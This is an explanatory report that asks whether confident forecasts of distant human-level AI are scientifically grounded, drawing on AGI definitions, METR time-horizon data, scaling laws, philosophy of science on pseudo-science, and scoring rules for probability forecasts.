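# Is the claim that human-level AI is far off scientifically grounded?

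## What does the claim that human-level AI is far off say?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Researchers and companies more often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* recounts how the term, once used by a small group of unfashionable researchers, came to steer trillions of dollars of investment. Many people say with confidence that such AI is decades or more away because deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, cannot reach it without a fundamental advance. By this they mean a new idea that would not come from more computing power, more data or ordinary refinement of existing methods. This report calls their view the distant claim. Critics reply that no model of AI progress supports so much confidence, and some call the claim pseudo-scientific. Part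 of the disagreement arises because people who make the distant claim do not all mean the same thing by it.

### What counts as human-level

How far off human-level AI is depends on how it is defined. By the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value. Plenty of valuable work is manual, so a strict reading of this definition requires good robots as well as good software. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind planned for a system at least as capable as 99% of skilled adults across many kinds of non-physical work. This requires more skill than OpenAI's definition but less breadth. Surveys of AI researchers have used a still more demanding target, machines that outperform humans at every task.

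Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a large survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Framing the same target differently can move the answers by another ten to fifteen years. Someone who says "not this century" about the automation of every job may therefore not disagree with someone who says "by 2035" about desk work. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, however, as Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

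By the loosest definition, human-level AI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. This definition requires generality but sets no standard of skill. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) deny that the term has a precise meaning or names any "particular imminent technology". Their objection applies to companies that announce AGI without saying what would count, and equally to anyone who says AGI is fifty years off, because nobody can say how far away an unspecified target is.

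### Deep learning and scaling

Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on data or by trial and error. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network gives good outputs on examples that were not used in training.

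A large language model is a network that has learned in this way to predict the next piece of a text. This stage is called pretraining. Today's systems also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers then connect the model to tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, and let it work in a loop of acting, looking at the result and acting again. A system that works in such a loop is called an agent.

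Scaling means making networks larger and training them on more data with more computing power. It is appealing because, over a wide range, a language model's error L in predicting text falls roughly as L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where C is the computing power spent on training, L₀ is a floor, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past results. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the part of the error above the floor by about 11%. Sarma and colleagues count these scaling laws among the informative inputs to forecasting. But the formula gives only prediction error, not whether a model can run a laboratory or manage a staff. People who think deep learning will suffice expect falling error and further training to go on producing such abilities, while people who claim human-level AI is far off expect this progress to stop short of human level.

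### How to write down a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. A single year is a poor way to give one. A fuller forecast gives, for every year t, the probability P(T ≤ t) that the year of arrival, T, is no later than t. This probability never falls as t increases, but it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may allow for the possibility that human-level AI never arrives. The median is the year in which the probability crosses 50%.

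Suppose two forecasters both give 2060 as their median date for human-level AI, but one gives a 15% chance that it arrives by 2032 and the other gives 0.1%. Both would say that human-level AI is decades away. A 15% chance is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six, while 0.1% is about the chance of tossing ten heads in a row. A government would prepare for 2032 if it believed the first forecast, but probably not if it believed the second.

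The same form works for smaller questions. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task the best AI system would be able to finish about half the time by the end of the year, measured by the hours a human engineer would need. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The best system at the time managed about five hours. By early March a newer one was estimated to manage 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, the forecast was specific enough for evidence to count against it within two months, which is seldom true of the claim that human-level AI is "decades away".

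### A requirement, a date and a confidence

The claim that human-level AI is far off has three parts: deep learning needs a fundamental advance to reach human-level AI, human-level AI is decades or more away, and it almost certainly won't arrive in the next several years. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The necessary advance might come within a year. Deep learning might be sufficient but still take forty years if money or electricity ran short. A forecaster can also expect a distant date while leaving a fair chance of a near one.

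People do combine the parts of the claim in different ways. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems that can handle unfamiliar puzzles, thinks the industry has relied too heavily on language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his 2024 remark that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet did not say in this remark when he expected AGI to arrive, but he measured the delay in years, where the claim that it is far off would lead one to expect decades.

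Shah and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They see no "fundamental blockers" under the current paradigm that would limit AI systems to human level, so they reject the requirement. But they say they are highly uncertain about timelines, and find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030.

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that AI will advance as fast as some predict, but rejects nearly everything else in the claim that human-level AI is far off. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) disputes a stronger thesis than human-level AI, that AI will soon automate its own improvement, far surpass human ability and transform the world within years. Williams expects all of this to happen more slowly and unevenly. But Williams also refuses to predict that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", and holds that responsible sceptics must allow that the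 other side might be right. Séb Krier, one of the sceptics Williams lists as responsible, contributed to the Google DeepMind paper that found 2030 plausible.

Others are also confident that human-level AI is far off. The law professor Ryan Calo has said it is "between a century and infinity" away, and an estimate on the EA Forum, a discussion site, puts the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at less than 0.1%.

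A little arithmetic shows how much work the confidence has to do. Let q be the probability that deep learning suffices without a fundamental advance. Let a be the chance of arrival by 2032 if it does suffice, and b the chance if it does not. Then

P(T ≤ 2032) = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

As an illustration, a forecaster who is 90% sure of the requirement, so that q is 0.1, and who sets a at 40% and b at 5% would get a total of 8.5%. About half of that comes from the possibility that the forecaster is wrong about deep learning. To get the total under 0.1% with the same a, the forecaster would have to be more than 99.75% sure of the requirement. They would also have to put b, the chance that a fundamental advance turns up and pays off by 2032, at roughly one in a thousand or less. Even a good argument that deep learning has a serious flaw bears only on q, so the forecaster would still need separate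 grounds for b.

### What "deep learning is not enough" can mean

The requirement is itself ambiguous, because people use "deep learning" for at least three different things.

Some people who make the claim are talking only about language models. In *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) retells how Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer, learned the word "water" while feeling water run over her hand. On this view, a machine that has only read about the world lacks something that a body supplies. Thorbecke grants that language models have proven far more grounded than critics expected. Even if the argument is sound, the remedy could still be deep learning, in the form of a neural network that learns from video, touch and a robot's movements. A gap in language models therefore does not establish that the field needs a fundamental advance.

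Others mean neural networks of every kind, and think human-level AI needs something besides trained weights, perhaps explicit symbols and rules. This is a much bolder claim, and people can easily arrive at it from a complaint that does not support it. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted AGI before the companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn better. This fairly describes a weakness in present systems, but it does not show whether the solution is a different way of training networks or something other than networks.

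The widest meaning covers today's whole mix of pretraining, reinforcement learning, tools and agents. Shah and colleagues mean something like this by the current paradigm "broadly interpreted". The claim that human-level AI is far off requires "not enough" to be true in this widest sense, because a shortfall in one ingredient matters little if another makes up for it. For example, an argument that predicting the next word can never yield reasoning might be correct about pretraining but not apply to a system that was trained for months with reinforcement learning on mathematics and can run its own programs.

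Tools blur the line between neural networks and symbolic software. When an AI system writes a proof and a conventional program checks it line by line, the checker is the kind of rule-following symbolic software that critics of neural networks have recommended. The result fits the view that networks need symbolic partners, but anyone who believes that even the combination falls short has to explain it.

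### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the usual measure of this ability, the time horizon. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has tracked time horizons on more than a hundred software tasks. Williams estimates that the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024.

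On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the hours that METR measured in 2025.

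On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a known estimate, and it was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. No person can yet read it as an argument. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change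 Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

Reinforcement learning works well for code and proofs because a machine can check whether the answer is right. Models trained this way do worse on tasks where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to determine how fast the gap is closing.

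AI agents do worse on ordinary office work than on METR's tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, a second OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), described its agents' performance as uneven. They finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two reports are compatible, since a well-defined task is easier than one that arrives in the middle of a working day. But the 46% rate suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on delegated work, compared with about forty hours on METR's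 tasks.

The gap looks wider when agents are held to an 80% success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to work out the length of real task that agents complete that often. By Faisal's account, it was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's comparison is evidence against reading the chart as a direct measure of how much of a job AI can take over. It gives little support to a wait of decades, because closing a 41-fold gap would take at least five to six doublings of the real-work task length, at whatever pace it grows.

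Present systems also lack most of what people gain from experience. A model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends, so it does not get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does over the first few months. Saved notes help, but they are a poor substitute for continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from experience after training. Ben Goertzel, another early promoter of AGI, has been working with Astra and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. How far such shortcomings put AI from human level is hard to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest on Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring what it can do.

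## What makes a forecast pseudo-scientific rather than merely wrong?

In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens, to the growth of internet use. He expected use to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of long-range AI forecasts, that it has since reached about 92% in the United States. Modis's forecast was badly wrong, but it was not pseudo-science. He gave a number and a method and presented the forecast as tentative, and anyone could check it against what happened.

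A pseudo-scientific forecast can still come true, as astrologers' forecasts occasionally do. So the date when human-level AI arrives won't settle whether people who are confident today had scientific grounds for their confidence.

### Predictions that could fail

The philosopher Karl Popper came to this problem in Vienna in 1919. In a lecture, Popper (1962, *Science*) recalled comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift. If the photographs had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory.

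Popper once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience. The theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Popper thought this was a weakness, because nothing anybody did could count against the theory, though Adler's admirers saw it as a strength.

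Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would conflict with it. Its supporters should say in advance which observations would refute it, and a success should count in its favour only if the prediction was risky. He also warned of the soothsayer's trick of making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

"Human-level AI will not arrive before 2050" passes this test, since an arrival in 2035 would refute it. "Human-level AI is decades away" does less well, because people can repeat it every year and push the date back each time. "Deep learning needs a fundamental advance" may not pass at all. Any system that reaches human level will contain some new idea, and a speaker who never defined "fundamental" or "deep learning" can call that idea fundamental afterwards. "Human-level AI will arrive one day" is no better, because no delay, however long,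 would refute it.

Popper's test is hard to apply because observations can be mistaken. An AI system, for example, may fail a test because the instructions were unclear, or pass because the answers were in its training data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper never thought one contrary result was enough to refute a theory in practice.

Some pseudo-sciences also pass the test. Astrologers, for example, make testable claims, which researchers have tested and refuted. Popper's answer, as Sven Ove Hansson reports in *Science and Pseudo-Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008, revised 2025), was that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation. This answer shifts attention from the wording of a forecast to the conduct of the forecasters.

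### Patches that predict nothing new

Imre Lakatos thought Popper had misjudged how scientists behave. In his BBC radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that scientists do not drop a theory just because facts contradict it. When Newton published his theory, it was common knowledge that it did not properly explain the moon's motion. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks whether the atmosphere has distorted the light, or proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it.

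Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core that its followers will not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Such adjustments are normal, but they should lead to new predictions. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* gives the usual definitions: a programme is theoretically progressive if it leads to at least one novel prediction, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of its novel predictions. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return decades ahead, and the comet came back after both men had died.

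In a degenerating programme, the adjustments only explain what has already happened. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, they devised explanations, including a theory of imperialism, but these led to no successful new predictions.

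The claim that human-level AI is far off can be read as a programme of this kind. Its core is that deep learning is not enough, and its protective belt is a list of things that deep learning cannot do. When an AI system does one of them, a defender may say that the task never required real intelligence. That could be true, but if the defender says so only afterwards and draws no new prediction from it, it is a patch in Lakatos's bad sense. The defender could instead say that the system succeeded because a computer can check the answers, and that until the end of 2029 AI will remain worse than people at tasks where no such check exists. This is also a patch, but it includes a prediction that could fail. Likewise, if somebody promises human-level AI within a year and then blames a shortage of chips, the excuse is useful only if they also predict what will happen once the chips arrive.

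Lakatos was also more patient than Popper. He thought a young research programme may need decades to produce anything, and he saw nothing dishonest in sticking to a degenerating one and trying to revive it, provided its record stays public. This is a good defence of a researcher who spends twenty years on an alternative to neural networks, but it does not justify telling the public that deep learning has already failed.

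### Claiming a reliability one lacks

Larry Laudan wanted to give up the search for a line between science and pseudo-science. In his 1983 paper, as Pigliucci quotes it, he called the question "uninteresting and, judging by its checkered past, intractable", and urged people to drop words like "pseudo-science". The past does look checkered, since critics have faulted Popper's criterion both for excluding legitimate science and for admitting some pseudo-science, and later proposals have had problems too. If Laudan is right, we need only ask whether the evidence supports the claim that human-level AI is far off, and calling the claim pseudo-scientific adds nothing but an insult.

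Pigliucci replies that this obituary was premature, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a renaissance of work on the subject since then. Hansson argues that the word "pseudoscience" is useful in practice because ordinary scientific discussion can correct some errors but not others. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will listen to colleagues and probably accept the correction, but a creationist who thinks that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus* will avoid the arguments that matter.

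Hansson first defines a pseudo-scientific claim as one that is not scientific but whose major proponents try to create the impression that it is. This definition would also cover a researcher who fakes data to get promoted, which people call fraud, not pseudo-science. Hansson therefore compares three biochemists. The first makes a single experimental error about a muscle protein. The second does sloppy work on all sorts of subjects. The third repeatedly runs sloppy experiments and always interprets them as support for the same rejected theory about the protein. Only the third is doing pseudo-science, because the other two are not promoting a doctrine.

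In Hansson's wider version, the major proponents need not call their doctrine science, but they must try to create the impression that it is the most reliable knowledge on its subject. He also gives a more exact form of the first condition, that the claim conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available. Together, these conditions mean that a doctrine on a scientific matter is pseudo-scientific if it is unreliable but its proponents present it as reliable knowledge.

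A guess presented as a guess is unscientific but not pseudo-scientific. Someone who says "my hunch is 2060, and I have no method" misleads nobody, but if they said that the science rules out anything before 2060, they would be claiming a reliability that their hunch does not have. One careless remark in an interview is not pseudo-science either, because pseudo-science requires a sustained effort to advance a doctrine.

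Under Hansson's definition, whether a claim is pseudo-scientific also depends on when it is made. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but insisting today that it is more than a very good approximation would be pseudo-scientific. Similarly, a forecast that was reasonable in 2015 may be unreasonable if repeated now.

Because nobody reliably knows when human-level AI will arrive, the claim that it is far off has no established date to contradict, which makes the definition harder to apply. A critic has to argue that the best available evidence leaves the date very uncertain, and that near-certainty conflicts with this evidence. A defender can answer with something that narrows the range of plausible dates, such as a tested model, a proof or a good forecasting record. The dispute is then about evidence, as Laudan wanted, but it includes whether the evidence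 supports the stated level of confidence.

Other philosophers prefer lists of symptoms. One compilation, cited by Hansson, gathered 70 criteria from 21 lists, which is too many to use. Four of the seven symptoms on an early list by Hansson apply readily to forecasts: deference to an authority, handpicked examples, unwillingness to run a possible test, and disregard of results that count against the theory. They are best used as warning signs, since good scientists show some of them too.

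### What forecasters ask of a forecast

People who study forecasting have narrower standards than philosophers, and theirs are easier to check. They first require a question clear enough that observers will agree on the answer when the time comes. But making a question easy to settle can change what it is about. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, and its forecasters gave a 96% chance. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too watered down to mean much for policy.

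Forecasters then want a probability, and they want to know where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor count three ways of convincing a sceptic.

An inductive forecast uses past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and this set of similar cases is called the reference class. Choosing a reference class takes judgement. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that the event also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. Each class may suggest a different probability, so a careful forecaster says which one the estimate rests on and how much the estimate would change with another.

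The deductive method uses a model of how the event comes about. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out how much rarer impacts become as their size increases, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

When neither method is available, a forecaster can offer a subjective probability, which is a personal judgement, and ask others to trust it because of past successes. Such trust requires a scored record of the forecaster's earlier predictions.

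### Scoring a probability

No single outcome contradicts a 20% forecast, because events with a 20% chance sometimes happen and usually don't. Forecasters address this with a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

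| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

If the true chance is t, a forecast of p can expect a score of

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t).

Only the term (p − t)² depends on the forecast, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting the true chance, and the closer a forecast is to the true chance, the better it scores on average. A 1% forecast therefore scores better on average than a 20% forecast only if the true chance is below 10.5%, the midpoint.

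Confident forecasters can look good for a long time under this rule. Suppose each of a series of separate events has a true chance of 20%. Somebody who says 1% every time will beat somebody who says 20% on about four events out of five, but by only 0.04 each time, and will lose by 0.34 on the other one. Over five events of which one happens, the 1% forecaster scores about 0.98 in total and the 20% forecaster 0.80, where lower is better. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2032, that will be slight evidence in favour of people who gave it a 1% chance over people who gave it 20%.

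The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If p is the forecast probability, the penalty is −ln(p) when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. When the event happens, a 20% forecast gets a penalty of 1.6, a 1% forecast gets 4.6, and a 0.1% forecast gets 6.9. A forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset. The 1% forecast has a lower expected penalty than the 20% forecast only if the true chance is below about 6.6%.

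### Testing a forecast about 2060 now

A forecast of human-level AI in 2060 should be testable before then. The forecaster presumably has a reason to think it will take that long, and that reason should have consequences for the next year or two. If the reason is that deep learning will stall, AI systems should soon stop improving at something, and the forecaster can say what it is and how likely that is to happen.

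Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that deep learning will stall well short of human level, which is odds of 9 to 1. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will keep a small firm's accounts for a year without help by the end of 2028 if deep learning is stalling, and a 60% chance if it is not. If a system does the job, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a stall by 10/60, which leaves 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If no system does it, the rule multiplies them by 90/40, which gives about 20 to 1, or 95%.

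Success would lower the forecaster's confidence by thirty percentage points, while failure would raise it by about five. A forecaster who gave those odds in advance and is still 90% sure after the success has either ignored the result or changed the odds without saying so.

If people who expect human-level AI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060 give the same odds on an exam score, the score won't show which group is right. Since benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real work, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend also studying how people's work changes when they use AI. Cotra's forecast of AI time horizons could be tested quickly but is less informative about whole jobs. Both sides should predict milestones that would distinguish their views, and anyone who expects human-level AI by 2030 must expect a good deal to happen by 2028.

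### Whether such forecasts can be scientific at all

Some critics would reject the whole exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which they consider too unreliable to guide governments. They find no suitable reference class, since past extinctions and industrial revolutions are little evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also find no adequate theory, because we can't predict technological progress and politics from physical laws as we can an asteroid's path.

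That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. People with proven skill at forecasting other things gave a median of 0.38%. The participants had incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

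Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record will not tell us whom to believe about extinction risk, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over. They also argue mathematically that a track record is a poor way to detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true chance of an event, and another does the same except that they report 1% whenever the true chance is lower. To be 95% sure of seeing the first score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule. The two forecasters differ on only about one event in a hundred, and on those events they differ by so little that luck affects their scores far more.

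These numbers are so large partly because rare and common events are scored together. A judge could detect the second forecaster's exaggeration from a few thousand of the 1% forecasts alone, by counting how many of the events happened. That is still far more forecasts of unlikely AI events than any forecaster's record is likely to contain.

The problem is at least as serious for someone who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at 0.1%. To support a figure this low by track record alone, a forecaster would need to have given similar odds to around 3,000 comparable events, none of which happened. Even if each event had a 0.1% chance, the probability of none happening would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Without such a record, the figure has to rest on a model or a reference class.

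The best-known reply is the Bayesian one, that a probability expresses how strongly somebody believes something given the evidence, so people can assign one to an event that has never happened and revise it as they learn more. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of this approach. The accusation is too strong, because they say they largely agree that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities for unique events. They object that these particular probabilities have no good support, and Bayes' rule cannot supply evidence that nobody has.

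A reader commenting below the essay raises a better objection, that uncertainty weakens the forecasts on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which may be a sound political principle but isn't evidence that the risk is small.

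The dispute applies only partly to the arrival of human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which happen often enough for forecasters to build a record. Human-level AI lies somewhere between a milestone and a unique event, since its arrival may be the last in a long series of measurable steps, even if nobody knows how many there are.

Fisher and Severini are more pessimistic. They argue that long-range views of AI depend on questions that are "not liable to scientific proof": whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep accelerating. They place the heavier burden on people who expect AI to transform society. But proof is too high a standard, since, as Lakatos insisted, no scientific theory meets it. And if their doubts about long-range prediction are right, they also apply to the claim that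 human-level AI is fifty years away. Those doubts would support people who decline to make long-range predictions, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited an analysis of AI's effects to ten years.

Popper also argued that no scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge. A fundamental advance in AI would be such growth. On a strict reading, his argument implies that no one can scientifically predict when the advance will come, or rule out that it will come by 2032.

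### A checklist

These standards apply equally to forecasts that human-level AI is near and forecasts that it is far off. A forecast can do badly on most of them and still be an honest guess. It becomes pseudo-scientific when its proponents keep presenting it as established knowledge.

1. Does the forecaster define human-level AI, and any "fundamental advance" it needs, clearly enough for others to recognise them?
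2. Does the forecast give probabilities for particular dates?
3. Does it rest on a model, a reference class or a proof that other people can check?
4. Does the forecaster have a scored record on similar questions?
5. What does the forecast imply for the next year or two that a rival forecast does not, and what result would change the forecaster's mind?
6. After a failed prediction, does the forecaster become less confident, or at least offer an explanation that predicts something new?
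7. Do the grounds support the degree of confidence that the forecaster expresses in public?

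## Does any model of AI progress support a confident distant date?

Critics of the claim that human-level AI is far off can argue against it in four steps, without knowing when human-level AI will arrive.

1. To be nearly certain that human-level AI is decades away, a forecaster needs a model of AI progress, which is an explicit account that turns stated inputs, such as computing power or research effort, into probabilities of arrival by date.
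2. No model of AI progress gives near-certainty that human-level AI is decades away.
3. The near-certainty must therefore come from somewhere else, usually from a sense of how hard the problem is.
4. A sense of how hard a problem is tells a forecaster little about when somebody will solve it.

The first step of the argument is slightly too strong, because a proof that machine learning cannot reach human level would support a confident distant date as well as a model would. The other steps depend on how well people's sense of difficulty has predicted dates, and on what probabilities the models give.

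### Intuition as a guide to dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2017 essay. He recalled that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if people could misjudge their own work so badly, those further from the leading project would do worse.

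Yudkowsky argued that not seeing how to do something feels much the same two years before somebody does it as fifty years before. He did not say that "fifty years" is usually wrong, and he granted that people had also said it when flight really was decades away. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. So a researcher who finds AI laborious today has learned little about how laborious it will be in five years.

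An obvious objection is that Yudkowsky chose his cases selectively. Nuclear fusion, by contrast, has taken much longer than predicted. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and more than seventy years later no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Testing how reliable "fifty years away" is as a forecast would require a list of all the technologies that informed people once put at fifty years, including forgotten ones that never arrived, and a count of how many arrived within ten, but Yudkowsky offered no such list.

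Even a perfect forecaster would sometimes predict a long wait shortly before the event happened, as Wright did. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if powered flight had had a steady one-in-fifty chance of arriving each year, the average wait would have been fifty years, but there would still have been a 4% chance of flight within two years and an 18% chance within ten. Wright's remark may therefore have been a reasonable estimate followed by an early success. But by the same arithmetic, an average wait of fifty years doesn't justify near-certainty that the event won't happen in the next ten.

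Fermi did better than the story suggests, since his 90% confidence left a 10% chance for what happened. The EA Forum estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2032 is a hundredth of that, or 0.1%.

The anecdotes suggest that a problem can feel about equally hard two years and fifty years before its solution. If so, how hard human-level AI feels now barely changes the relative odds of those two timelines. That feeling can't justify near-certainty about a distant date, and it isn't evidence that human-level AI is close.

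### A question to a panel

Yudkowsky's evidence that confident people have no model comes from a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do in the next two years.

After a silence, two of the panellists answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. AI systems at the time got 50 to 60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years. A few months later, researchers reported a big improvement, though it fell short of 80%.

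Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone who can say what AI won't do in ten years should find it easy to name less impressive feats that it won't manage in two. The panellists had no such predictions ready, so he concluded that they had no model.

This conclusion is hasty, because Yudkowsky asked for the *least* impressive feat. That put his question at the edge of what AI could do, where any honest forecaster is least sure. The panellists would surely have agreed that no AI would be running a hospital in two years. Long-range forecasts can also be safer than short-range ones. For example, we can be more confident that July will be warmer than January than that it will rain on a given day in March.

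Weather forecasters can be sure about July because they understand the seasons. A researcher who can't say what AI will do in two years but is sure about the next thirty would need to know of a similar regularity, and stating it would amount to giving a model. According to Yudkowsky, nobody on the panel gave one, but this is one side's account, and the panel is unnamed.

### "Between a century and infinity"

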